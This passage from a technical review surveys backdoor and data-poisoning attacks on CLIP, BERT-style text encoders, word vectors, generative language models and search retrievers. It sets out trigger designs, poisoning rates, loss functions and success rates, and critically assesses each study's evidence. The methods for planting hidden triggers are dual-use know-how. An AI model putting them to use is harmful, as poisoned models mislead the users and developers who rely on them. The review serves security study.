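Training 32 models for every setting was too expensive for a larger set of experiments, so Carlini and Terzis introduced a measure that varies less between runs and needs only eight. It compares how similar patched images are to one another with how similar ordinary images are:

z = [ avg cos(f(u + trigger), f(v + trigger)) − avg cos(f(u), f(v)) ] / σ

Here f is the image encoder, u and v are random images, and σ is the standard deviation of the similarities between ordinary images. A z-score of 0 means that the patch does not make images more alike.

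With 0.01% of the data poisoned, patched images had an average similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for ordinary ones. Carlini and Terzis describe this difference as five standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of 0.68 / 5, or about 0.14. Their printed formula instead divides by the variance, about 0.0185, which would give a score of 37. The formula must contain an error, since the scores they report for successful backdoors are between 5 and 6.

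They justify the measure by showing that the more similar two images are, the more likely they are to get the same label. However, the z-score only shows whether patched images cluster together, not whether they cluster in the target class. Dai and colleagues later found dense clusters of triggered images in image-only encoders even where the attack success rate was low. The experiments that use the z-score are therefore better evidence of how well an encoder learns the patch than of how often a classifier gives the attacker's answer.

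### Patch position, patch size and model size

Carlini and Terzis expected a patch in a fixed position to be easier to learn than one that moves around, and with few poisoned pairs it was. When they poisoned 75 pairs, a patch always placed in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while randomly placed patches gave a score close to zero.

Above about 300 pairs, placing the patch at random became far more effective than placing it in the corner, where adding more pairs helped only a little. The backdoor from random placement also worked equally well wherever the patch appeared in the test image, while the corner backdoor weakened when the patch moved. An attacker who puts a sticker on a real object can't control where it will appear in a photograph, so the corner results may overstate what a small number of pairs could achieve in practice.

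The patch can be very small. The researchers tested different sizes on images 224 pixels wide, with 0.0025% of the data poisoned. A patch 2 pixels wide had no useful effect, but one 4 pixels wide, covering about 0.03% of the picture, worked. The effect grew up to a width of 16 pixels. Larger patches were not significantly better, and the effect may have begun to decline at 32 pixels.

Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, z-scores ranged from 0.3 to 5.4 across runs. With 30 million, every run scored between 5.1 and 5.9. A small model may not have the capacity to learn the patch along with everything else, so a failed attack on a small test model is weak evidence that a larger one would be safe.

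### Does the number of poisoned pairs matter, or their share?

Carlini and Terzis couldn't afford to train on larger datasets, so they tested smaller ones. With 300 poisoned pairs, the z-score stayed almost constant between 50,000 and 3 million training examples, although the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 pairs, the z-score stayed steady up to a million examples, then dropped at 2 and 3 million. They conclude that once an attacker inserts enough pairs, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack.

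The same results are also consistent with the attack needing a minimum share of the dataset. The 75 pairs stopped being enough between 1 and 2 million examples, where their share fell from 0.0075% to 0.00375%. If the minimum were in that range, 300 pairs would be enough until the dataset reached 4 to 8 million examples, but the largest dataset in this experiment had only 3 million. The experiment therefore shows that the attack survives considerable dilution, but not that the required number of pairs never increases.

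OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Poisoning 0.01% of that dataset would take 40,000 pairs, while 300 poisoned pairs would make up only 0.000075% of it.

Targeted poisoning gives some evidence that the number of poisoned pairs needed grows with the dataset. Three poisoned pairs succeeded 40% of the time on Conceptual Captions, while 15 succeeded 20% of the time on a larger set of 15 million pairs from YFCC. Carlini and Terzis nevertheless describe the larger dataset as not much harder to poison. The two datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause of the difference in success.

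Research on language models supports the idea that a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned examples, whatever the size of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on all of them, even though the larger models trained on up to 20 times as much clean data. The proportion of batches containing poison also made little difference. These models learn to predict text, so the result may not carry over to matching images with captions.

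Carlini and Terzis poisoned 0.01% of their image-text pairs, while earlier attacks without false labels needed roughly 1% of the data. They conclude that multimodal models require far fewer poisoned examples, but the gap is much smaller in absolute numbers. They used 300 poisoned pairs, and Saha and colleagues, who attacked image-only encoders, used about 650 poisoned images in their main test. Saha's training set had only about 130,000 images, and in a set of 50,000 pairs, 300 poisoned pairs would be 0.6% of the data. False captions probably do make the attack easier because they name the target directly, but comparing percentages from datasets of such different sizes exaggerates the advantage.

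### When the zero-shot classifier is fooled and the linear probe isn't

Carlini and Terzis found that a linear probe was vulnerable to targeted poisoning exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. For reasons they did not explain, the zero-shot classifier could be vulnerable to a backdoor even when a linear probe on the same encoder was not.

The geometry allows it. A zero-shot classifier compares a patched image with a caption, while a linear probe has learned where real pictures of the class lie. Let a be the similarity of the patched image to the caption, and b that of a real picture of the class to the same caption. The similarity between the two images is then

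cos = ab + √(1 − a²) · √(1 − b²) · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the parts of the two embeddings that are at right angles to the caption. CLIP's matching images and captions typically have a similarity of only about 0.3. If a and b are both 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.91 cos φ, which can be anything from −0.82 to 1. If the remaining parts are unrelated, the similarity is 0.09, about the same as for two random images in Carlini and Terzis's model. Two images can therefore match the same caption equally well without being close to each other.

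Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack is likely to fail when the training data has few captioned pictures of the target. They repeated Carlini and Terzis's attack on 500,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 500 poisoned pairs, and trained a linear probe for 100 ImageNet classes. The attack worked at least 94% of the time when the target was a street sign or a ski mask, but almost never when it was a Rottweiler, a Komondor (another dog breed) or a lorikeet (a kind of parrot). They explain that the data had very few captioned pictures of these three animals, so CLIP never learned to connect their names with their appearance. As a result, poisoned pairs that tied the patch to the word "Rottweiler" did not tie it to pictures of Rottweilers.

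A zero-shot classifier could still be fooled in such a case, because it relies only on the link between the patch and the word. A few hundred poisoned captions could also move the embeddings of rare class names most easily. If the text encoder moved a class name's embedding towards those of the patched images, the trigger would change the zero-shot prediction but not a linear probe's, because a linear probe doesn't use the text encoder. Either mechanism could produce what Carlini and Terzis saw. Zhang and colleagues tested only linear probes, so their experiment doesn't confirm the explanation.

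### Adding correctly captioned pictures to the poison

Zhang and colleagues adapted CorruptEncoder to image-text training by using two kinds of poisoned pairs. Half are like Carlini and Terzis's, with the patch on an unrelated background and a caption that names the target class. These pairs tie the patch to the class name. The other half add the missing link between the class name and the object's appearance. Each shows an object from the target class, pasted on a background without the patch, with a caption that correctly names it.

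The caption connects the trigger to the object, and the two never appear in the same picture. The image-only version of CorruptEncoder instead puts both in one picture and relies on random crops to connect them.

The table gives attack success rates for linear probes. Each attack used 500 poisoned pairs, so CorruptEncoder had only half as many pairs with the patch.

| Target class | Clean encoder | Patched images only | CorruptEncoder |
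|---|---|---|---|
| Street sign | 1.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Ski mask | 1.4% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Rottweiler | 1.7% | 0% | 57.0% |
| Komondor | 0.3% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Lorikeet | 1.9% | 0.1% | 89.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 47.7% and 49.0%, compared with 48.4% for a clean encoder. Adding correctly captioned pictures made almost no difference for the two common classes, as the explanation predicts. The backdoor failed for the rare classes without these pictures and worked with them, though success rates for the dog breeds were still well below those for the common classes. Linking patched images to real ones through captions doesn't guarantee that the encoder will place them close together, so the incomplete result is unsurprising.

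Carlini and Terzis's attacker needs only captions and arbitrary images if the target class is already well represented in the training data. CorruptEncoder's attacker also needs a few pictures of the target class and has to cut the objects out of them.

### Later tests on more data and other networks

The 50% from Carlini and Terzis's experiment is now a low estimate. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used the same general set-up and reached 100% at the same poisoning rate of 0.01%. That was about 230 pairs, because many image links had expired and they could obtain only 2.3 million of the Conceptual Captions pairs. They also trained on CC12M, a similar collection of about 12 million pairs, and on RedCaps, a collection of captioned pictures from Reddit.

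Several differences could explain the higher success rate. Huang and colleagues always used "banana" as the target, partly because the word is frequent in Conceptual Captions, whereas Carlini and Terzis drew target classes at random from ImageNet, probably including many rare ones. Huang and colleagues also wrote their poisoned captions from fixed templates, like the class descriptions in the zero-shot test, while Carlini and Terzis used captions from the training data. The two teams used different optimisers and learning rates as well. No experiment has separated these factors, so the 100% success rate is best read as the result for a favourable target, and the 50% rate as an average over easier and harder targets.

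Huang and colleagues also tried other triggers and a second kind of image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows zero-shot attack success rates on ImageNet. The first three columns of results are for ResNet-50.

| Trigger | Poisoning rate | Conceptual Captions | CC12M | RedCaps | ViT-B/16, Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.9% | 99.8% (at 0.1%) |
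| Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 94.9% | 19.0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 99.3% | 85.4% | 41.4% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 83.8% | 92.3% | 35.8% | 12.2% |
| Faint overlaid picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 96.0% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Repeating pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 61.7% | 97.9% | 82.9% |

In the second row, the attacker put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas and left the captions unchanged. The attack still worked more than 90% of the time with ResNet-50, so the captions don't have to be false. It took about seven times as many poisoned pairs as the ordinary patch attack. It resembles Saha and colleagues' attack on unlabelled images, in which the trigger also appears only with the target class.

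The triggers that alter the whole image needed ten times as many pairs as the patch and still did worse in most cases. Their success rates also varied widely between datasets. Slight warping, for example, had a success rate of 92.3% on CC12M and 35.8% on RedCaps, so an experiment with one of these triggers on a single dataset is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

ViT-B/16 has more parameters than ResNet-50, yet it was much less vulnerable to three of the six triggers. Carlini and Terzis's finding that larger models are more vulnerable may therefore hold only between models of a similar design. The patch worked on both networks, but the transformer's result is for a poisoning rate of 0.1%, so the table doesn't show whether 0.01% would have been enough.

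All these models were weak classifiers. The encoders poisoned with the patch had a zero-shot accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of 17.0% when trained on Conceptual Captions, 27.1% on CC12M and 29.9% on RedCaps, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. The patch attack didn't weaken noticeably as accuracy rose from 17% to 30%, but modern encoders are much more accurate than that, so the same may not be true of them.

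The CC12M result also doesn't show whether the number or the share of poisoned pairs matters. Huang and colleagues kept the share at 0.01%, so the number rose with the size of the dataset. Training on all 12 million pairs with only about 230 of them poisoned would separate the two.

Much of the newer work uses a higher poisoning rate rather than a larger dataset. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) still uses ResNet-50 and Conceptual Captions for its main comparison, with a poisoning rate of 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% in Carlini and Terzis's best-known result. An attack that succeeds under these conditions might fail at the lower rate.

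To study stronger encoders, researchers often start from a finished CLIP model. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) added backdoors to the vision transformers ViT-B/32 and the much larger ViT-L/14 by continuing their training on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. This shows what could happen to a company that adapts CLIP using contaminated data, but not how many poisoned pairs would survive among hundreds of millions in the original training run. None of these experiments trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP whose loss scores each image-caption pair separately, so they don't show whether that loss would change the result.

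The possible consequences have grown since the original experiment. Carlini and Terzis defended publishing their attack partly by arguing that, to their knowledge, nobody yet used multimodal contrastive classifiers where security was critical. By September 2026, *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* listed safety-critical applications among the typical uses of CLIP, along with image search and vision-language models.

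### A backdoor that nobody planted

Huang and colleagues also found what appears to be an accidental backdoor in Conceptual Captions. The dataset contains 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pairs make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate at which the patch attack succeeded.

To test whether models had learned this as a trigger, the researchers searched for a pattern that would make any image match the cake caption. They found one for their own model and another for a public ResNet-50 trained on CC12M and released by OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. When they added these patterns to ImageNet pictures, their own model classified the pictures zero-shot as the cake caption 92.38% of the time, and OpenCLIP's did so 98.92% of the time.

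A search of this kind can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor. To check for this, Huang and colleagues ran it twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption, and the patterns it found worked only 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. The comparison isn't quite equal because the cake search started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. The results are still reasonable evidence that a few hundred repetitive pairs in a web dataset can create a trigger by accident, and that one such trigger has already reached a publicly released model.

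## How are text encoders backdoored, and is poisoned text alone enough?

The remaining category, text-on-text, covers encoders trained only on text. The best-known attacks in this category all change the weights of a finished encoder. There is much less evidence on whether an attacker could achieve the same result just by adding text to the training data.

### What BERT learns from plain text

Most of these experiments use BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the usual version outputs 768 numbers for each token. During training, some tokens are hidden and BERT learns to predict them from the rest of the passage. Nobody has to label the text, because the original tokens are the correct answers. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original document.

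The software adds a token called CLS, short for "classification", to the start of every text. It doesn't stand for any word. In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from the others, so the 768 numbers the network outputs for CLS can reflect the whole text. Text classifiers commonly use these numbers as the text's embedding, and the attacker usually wants to control them.

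People also use text encoders differently from image encoders. A linear probe leaves the encoder fixed, but BERT's users normally fine-tune it, which means they add a small classifier and continue training all the weights on their own labelled examples. The backdoor therefore has to survive further training on data the attacker may never see.

### RIPPLe needs labelled data from a similar task

Of these attacks, RIPPLe requires the attacker to know the most about how the encoder will later be used. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) tested it on film reviews, offensive comments and spam. The attacker has to know the task and have labelled examples for it, either from the victim's own dataset or from a public one for a similar task. The target is a label, such as "positive", so RIPPLe is close to a supervised backdoor.

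The simplest approach would be to train BERT on reviews, some of them with a trigger word and the label "positive", and publish the weights. The victim's fine-tuning can undo this. Let L_P be the poisoning loss, which is low when triggered texts get the attacker's label, and L_FT the loss on the victim's clean data. One fine-tuning step changes the poisoning loss by approximately

change in L_P ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

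where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and each ∇ is a gradient, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. If the gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the poisoning loss rises and the backdoor weakens. RIPPLe adds a penalty for this:

loss = L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If a network has only two weights, and ∇L_P is (1, 0.5) and ∇L_FT is (−1, 1), the dot product of the gradients is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, a fine-tuning step raises the poisoning loss by about 0.05, and the penalty is 0.5λ. If ∇L_FT were (1, 1), the dot product would be 1.5, so fine-tuning would strengthen the backdoor and the penalty would be zero. The penalty steers the attacker's training towards weights where both losses can fall. An attacker without the victim's data estimates L_FT from a similar dataset.

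Kurita and colleagues combined this with "embedding surgery", which replaces the trigger's embedding before RIPPLe begins. "Embedding" here means the vector BERT uses to represent a token on input, not the encoder's output. The attacker finds ten words that strongly indicate the target class, such as "great" and "amazing" for positive reviews, and gives the trigger the average of their vectors, so it starts out with a roughly positive meaning. Fine-tuning hardly changes the trigger's vector because the trigger is a rare word that seldom appears in the victim's data.

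The table shows how often the trigger made the classifier put texts from the other class into the attacker's class. The triggers were nonsense words such as "cf". Each film review contained one, each comment three and each email 30.

| Task | Attacker's data | No backdoor | Simple poisoning | RIPPLe | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Victim's dataset | 4.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
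| Film reviews | Other film reviews | 4.2% | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Offensive comments | Victim's dataset | 7.3% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Offensive comments | Other comments | 7.3% | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Spam | Victim's dataset | 0.4% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam | Other emails | 0.4% | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary film reviews stayed above 92% with the full method, compared with 92.9% for a clean model. The spam results are much weaker than they look because two of the attacks damaged the filter enough for a user to notice. Simple poisoning reduced the filter's F1 score, which accounts for both missed spam and false alarms, from 99.0 to 41.0. The full method reduced it to 68.8 when the attacker used other emails as data. Only the 57.8% attack left the filter working normally, and it required the victim's own dataset. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam is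 hard to disguise because it repeats obvious signals, such as offers of quick riches.

The trigger can also be a word that people ordinarily use. When the researchers used the names of five technology companies as triggers, adding one to a negative review always changed the prediction to positive. A company could use this to distort automated summaries of what people write about it.

The backdoor's success depends on how the victim fine-tunes. With a higher learning rate, smaller batches and different film reviews as the attacker's data, the full method's success rate fell from 100% to 52.8%, and without surgery it was 29.6%. Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, raised the learning rate further and measured only 16% to 18% for RIPPLe without surgery, against 8.9% for a clean model. Larger steps probably damage the backdoor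 more because RIPPLe's penalty considers only a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many. Fine-tuning also mostly changes the later layers, so Li, Song and colleagues extended the poisoning loss to all layers, which raised the success rate to between 51% and 57%.

### A made-up target for any task

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, designed an attack that doesn't require the attacker to know the later task. The attacker chooses a list of 768 numbers, such as all 1s, and trains BERT to produce it as the CLS output whenever the text contains the trigger. They call this list a predefined output representation. Any classifier that uses the CLS output then receives nearly the same input for all triggered texts, so it gives them the same label.

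As in BadEncoder, the attacker trains one copy of the encoder and keeps another fixed as a reference. For ordinary text, the loss is

loss = Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′)

where Tᵢ is the output for token i in the copy being trained, Tᵢ′ is the reference's output for the same token, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two lists of numbers. For text with the trigger, it is

loss = MSE(T_CLS, V) + Σ MSE(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′)

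where V is the made-up target and the sum covers all tokens except CLS.

In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues planted nine triggers at once, using 20,000 Wikipedia passages for each trigger plus 100,000 ordinary ones. None of the passages had labels, but 64% contained a trigger.

### Why the attacker plants several triggers

A list of 1s has no meaning, so the attacker can't know which class a future classifier will assign to it. For example, a trigger that makes a filter label any email containing it as spam would be useless to a spammer. Shen and colleagues therefore gave each trigger a different target, hoping to have at least one trigger for each class.

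With two classes, an attacker can use V for one trigger and −V for another. Suppose the classifier chooses the class by the sign of w·V + b. If w·V is 3 and b is 0.5, V gives 3.5 and −V gives −2.5, so the two triggers lead to opposite classes. This works whenever w·V is larger in absolute value than b. For tasks with more classes, the researchers divided the 768 numbers into three blocks of 256 and filled each block with all 1s or all −1s, which gives eight target vectors.

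They repeated the training ten times and measured the share of classes that at least one trigger reached. For comparison, the last column gives the average share that n triggers would reach if each led to one of k classes at random, which is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

| Task | Classes | Triggers | Classes reached | If triggers landed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 4 | 8 | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 8 | 90% | 90% |
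| YouTube | 9 | 8 | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube | 9 | 16 | 82% | 85% |

The results are close to the benchmark, so the number of triggers probably matters more than how carefully their targets are spaced. Poor spacing can still reduce the number of classes reached. When the targets changed gradually from all −1s to all 1s, nine triggers reached only 45.6% of the YouTube classes, compared with 65% for random placement, presumably because neighbouring targets often fell in the same class.

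A trigger that can reach a class may also have a low success rate, because one trigger word may have too little influence in a long text. Shen and colleagues therefore counted how many times they had to insert the trigger to change the label. With the same five trigger words for both attacks, their attack needed an average of 1.00 insertions for short film reviews, 1.53 for long ones and 6.17 for a set of long emails. RIPPLe with surgery, which they trained on the short reviews, needed 1.00, 4.03 and 8.85. The difference was largest on a new task, detecting abuse on Twitter, where RIPPLe needed 6.27 insertions and their own attack needed 1.14.

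The attack can also target outputs other than CLS. Software that finds names in a text classifies each token separately, so the researchers made a version that changes the output for every token. With one trigger, accuracy on the names fell from 98.47% to zero. The researchers also backdoored five other text encoders, including RoBERTa and XLNet, where the attack needed an average of one to three trigger insertions in product reviews.

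### What fine-tuning erases

Shen and colleagues used 8,000 examples for fine-tuning in most of their tests. With more examples, most triggers stayed effective until about 128,000, when some began to fail. At 512,000, the attack no longer worked. Training for 25 passes over a smaller dataset did not stop the attack, so new examples seem to matter more than longer training. Shen and colleagues note that most public text classification datasets have fewer than 100,000 examples.

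Fine-tuning also weakens a trigger more when the word matters to the task. In product reviews, the trigger "bad" had to be inserted almost 15 times and "great" more than eight, while "can" needed about two insertions. Learning to judge reviews changes how the model treats "bad", which interferes with the behavior the attacker attached to it.

To find out where the backdoor is stored, Shen and colleagues swapped the input vectors of a clean and a backdoored BERT. The backdoored model's output for triggered text did not change when it used the clean model's vectors, and the trigger had no effect on the clean model when it used the backdoored model's vectors. A user therefore can't remove this backdoor by replacing the input vectors. In one example, the CLS token in the backdoored model gave the trigger high attention from the seventh layer onwards, while in the clean model it gave the same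 word little attention.

### BadCSE redirects or reverses sentence embeddings

*Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) presents *BadCSE*, an attack on encoders that use contrastive learning to produce sentence embeddings for purposes such as search. The attack builds on SimCSE, a method that continues BERT's training. SimCSE's unlabelled version forms a positive pair by processing the same sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time. The labelled version pairs each sentence with one that follows logically from it, and uses a sentence that contradicts it as an extra negative.

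The attacker changes the partners of triggered sentences. In the targeted attack, the partner is always the same sentence, such as an enthusiastic comment about a documentary. In the non-targeted attack, it is the original sentence without the trigger, but the attacker reverses the sign of every number in its embedding. The loss for a triggered sentence then rewards a high value of

cos( f(x + trigger), −f(x) )

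so training pushes the triggered sentence to the opposite side of the embedding space from its original. The labelled version of either attack also uses the sentence's former partner as a negative. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training set, which was 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in the unlabelled version and 27,560 examples in the labelled one.

Chen and colleagues report a 97.70% success rate for the targeted attack. This figure is the average of two scores, 97.34% and 98.05%, for how closely triggered sentences match the target sentence on two benchmarks, not the share of triggered sentences that got the attacker's label. They describe the score both as a similarity and as a rank correlation with human ratings, but they gave every pair the same rating, and a rank correlation is undefined when one of the lists is constant. The score is therefore probably an average similarity of about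 0.98.

The attack's success rates on downstream classifiers are more informative. With the labelled version, they ranged from 57.06% to 100% on six tasks. The lowest was for distinguishing subjective from objective sentences, a task where the classifier had low confidence in its prediction for the target sentence. BadEncoder has the same weakness, since it needs the classifier to label the reference image correctly. Chen and colleagues kept the encoder fixed in these tests, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive the full fine-tuning used by Kurita and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues.

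The "194.86%" fall in performance refers to the non-targeted attack. The benchmarks contain pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is 1 if the encoder ranks the pairs in the same order as people do, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if the order is exactly reversed. The fall is

|ρ(backdoored) − ρ(clean)| / ρ(clean)

On one benchmark, the trigger lowered the correlation from 0.8566 to −0.8221, a fall of 195.97%. On the other, the correlation fell by 193.74%, making the average fall 194.86%. A fall of 100% would mean the encoder's ranking had become useless, and a fall of 200% would mean it had been exactly reversed.

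The scores reverse because the researchers put the trigger in only one sentence of each pair. Since cos(−a, b) = −cos(a, b), the most similar pairs get the lowest scores. A search engine with this encoder would rank the least relevant documents first. If both sentences contained the trigger, the signs would cancel and the score would look normal.

On text without the trigger, the targeted backdoor barely lowered the labelled version's correlation on the same benchmark, from 0.863 with ordinary SimCSE to 0.861. The unlabelled version's correlation fell further, from 0.829 to 0.785.

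### All three attacks need control of the training

In all three studies the attacker retrains the encoder, which isn't clear from the name "text-on-text". RIPPLe needs the gradients of two losses, Shen and colleagues' attack needs a second copy of BERT as a reference, and the non-targeted form of BadCSE reverses embeddings during training. Someone who can only contribute text can't do any of this.

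The training text alone wouldn't install Shen and colleagues' backdoor, although the attack can look like data poisoning because the text has no labels. If someone added the same 180,000 triggered passages to BERT's original training data, BERT would mainly learn that odd words sometimes appear in Wikipedia articles, because only the attacker's loss links those words to the made-up target.

The labelled, targeted form of BadCSE is a partial exception. Each poisoned example combines a triggered sentence with the target sentence as its partner and the former partner as a negative, and an encoder could learn from these examples through the ordinary contrastive loss. An attacker who added them to a labelled dataset might therefore be able to plant the backdoor without running the training. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, and it would still require labelled examples, not plain text.

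### Changing the meaning of words

The closest example of poisoning through unlabelled text alone involves older methods such as GloVe and word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster et al., 2020) showed that people who can edit public text can move these vectors to positions they choose.

GloVe learns two vectors, w and c, for each word and adjusts them so that for words u and v

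w(u) · c(v) + b(u) + b′(v) ≈ log C(u, v)

where C(u, v) measures how often the words appear near each other, and the two b terms correct for words that are common everywhere. An attacker who adds text containing both words raises C directly. If it rises from 10 to 1,000, its logarithm goes from 2.3 to 6.9, and training has to increase the left side to match, for example by bringing w(u) and c(v) into line. The attacker can also place a word among the usual neighbours of another word, which makes their vectors similar even if the two words never appear together.

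Schuster and colleagues used this to make a chosen résumé the top result for searches such as "iOS", and to hide company names from software that looks for names. They also made a translation system confuse an invented word with a chosen English word, whatever the target language. The attacker needed only a small sample of the training text and didn't have to know which model the victim would use.

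This is data poisoning that carries over to several downstream tasks, but it isn't a backdoor with a trigger, because the altered word affects the software's output whenever anyone uses it. An invented word is more like a trigger because nobody else would use it. But the attack still only gives one word a meaning, whereas a trigger in BERT has to override the meaning of the rest of the text. Schuster and colleagues focused on fixed word vectors, so their experiments don't show whether the method would work on encoders that take context into account.

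### Poisoned documents in language models

The evidence is stronger for language models that generate text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions trained 72 models from scratch, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained the beginning of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The models were meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

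Poisoning worked for every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly worse text, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

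In a separate test on an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, a trigger made the model switch from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the original training would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant.

These models generate text rather than encode it, which changes how the poison works. A generative model learns to continue text, so a document with gibberish after the trigger trains it directly on the behaviour the attacker wants. BERT learns to fill in missing words, so a poisoned document could train it to predict certain words near a trigger. But no document can specify the CLS embedding, which classifiers use. Poisoned text might still affect that embedding indirectly, and 250 documents might be enough, but this experiment doesn't test either possibility.

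### Poisoned training pairs for search

The encoders behind search engines are a more practical case, between poisoning plain text and fully controlling the training. A dense retriever embeds a question and a large collection of passages, then returns the passages whose embeddings best match the question's. Developers often train it contrastively on questions paired with passages that answer them. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, backdoored such a retriever by changing only data.

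The trigger is a grammatical mistake of the kind English learners make. The researchers introduced mistakes into both the question and the answering passage in 20% of the training pairs, but kept each question paired with the right passage. They then planted 10,000 passages with similar mistakes in a search collection of 21 million. A question in correct English gets normal results, but if someone asks how tall "the actors who plays Hagrid" is, the retriever might return a planted advertisement for a skirt.

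The attack works because the encoder learns during training to use grammatical mistakes to match questions with passages. If a question contains mistakes and only one of the candidate passages does too, the encoder can identify the right passage by its mistakes. This is less reliable when the negatives include other poisoned passages. In one test, removing them raised the share of ungrammatical questions that returned a planted passage in the top five results from 10.3% to 50.1%.

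With the standard mixture of negatives, that share ranged from 8.8% to 52.2% across five question sets, compared with at most 1.5% for error-free questions. In the top 50 results, it was 31% to 74%. Accuracy on error-free questions hardly changed. The main results don't show exactly how much of the effect comes from the poisoning, because they don't include ungrammatical questions put to an unpoisoned retriever, which might also favour ungrammatical passages somewhat.

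The paper's headline poisoning rate of 0.048% is the planted share of the search collection. The attacker also had to alter 20% of the training pairs, which is much more demanding. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) separates these two kinds of access and deals with attackers who add passages to the collection without retraining the model, which is not a backdoor in the encoder. Long and colleagues' attacker needs access to both the collection and the training data. That training data consists of matched pairs, so this result doesn't show what unlabelled text can do either.

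In some newer work on retrievers, the attacker still supplies the encoder. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026) studies AI agents that search repeatedly before they answer a question. The attacker retrains a retriever on 27,500 clean and 2,752 poisoned examples and publishes it, but can't change the victim's documents. The poisoned examples pair questions that contain the trigger with passages of little relevance, so that the agent doesn't find the evidence it needs.

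In one test, the trigger "author" reduced the agent's F1 score, a measure of the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, from 54.0 to 25.6. Across two retrievers, two question sets and three triggers, the score fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without a trigger, the score stayed within two points of what the agent achieved with the original retriever. The trigger remains active throughout the search because every request to the retriever includes the user's original question, even when the agent writes a new query. Xu and colleagues also designed attacks that make the retriever keep returning one existing document, and others that increase the agent's running costs by making it search for longer.

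### Why a text trigger is hard to find

Defenders who suspect a backdoor can try to reconstruct its trigger. With images, they can start from a random patch, calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the output, adjust all the pixels together and repeat. Words can't be adjusted gradually, because there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". Shen and colleagues note that this is why Neural Cleanse, a well-known reconstruction method, can't be applied directly to text.

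Gradients can still provide hints. If a token has the input vector e and the loss has the gradient g at that point, replacing the token with one whose vector is e′ changes the loss by approximately

(e′ − e) · g

A defender can use this approximation to rank the whole vocabulary in one calculation. But it is reliable only when e′ is close to e, and the vectors of different words can be far apart. So the defender has to test the top-ranked candidates one by one, and the real trigger may not be among them. Optimising the vector directly doesn't solve this, because the result may not correspond to any word.

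The alternative is to insert each word of the vocabulary into sample texts and count how often the label changes, as Kurita and colleagues did. For film reviews and offensive comments, the triggers stood out as rare words with unusually strong effects. For spam, where the backdoor was weaker, the triggers were harder to distinguish.

BERT's usual English vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, so testing each one on 100 texts takes 3 million predictions. Testing all 900 million ordered pairs of tokens would take 90 billion, and Li and colleagues point out that the computation grows exponentially with the length of the trigger. Shen and colleagues often had to insert a working trigger several times before a long email changed class, so a defender who inserts each word only once per text has a better chance of finding the trigger in short texts.

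## What does it cost to create a backdoored encoder?

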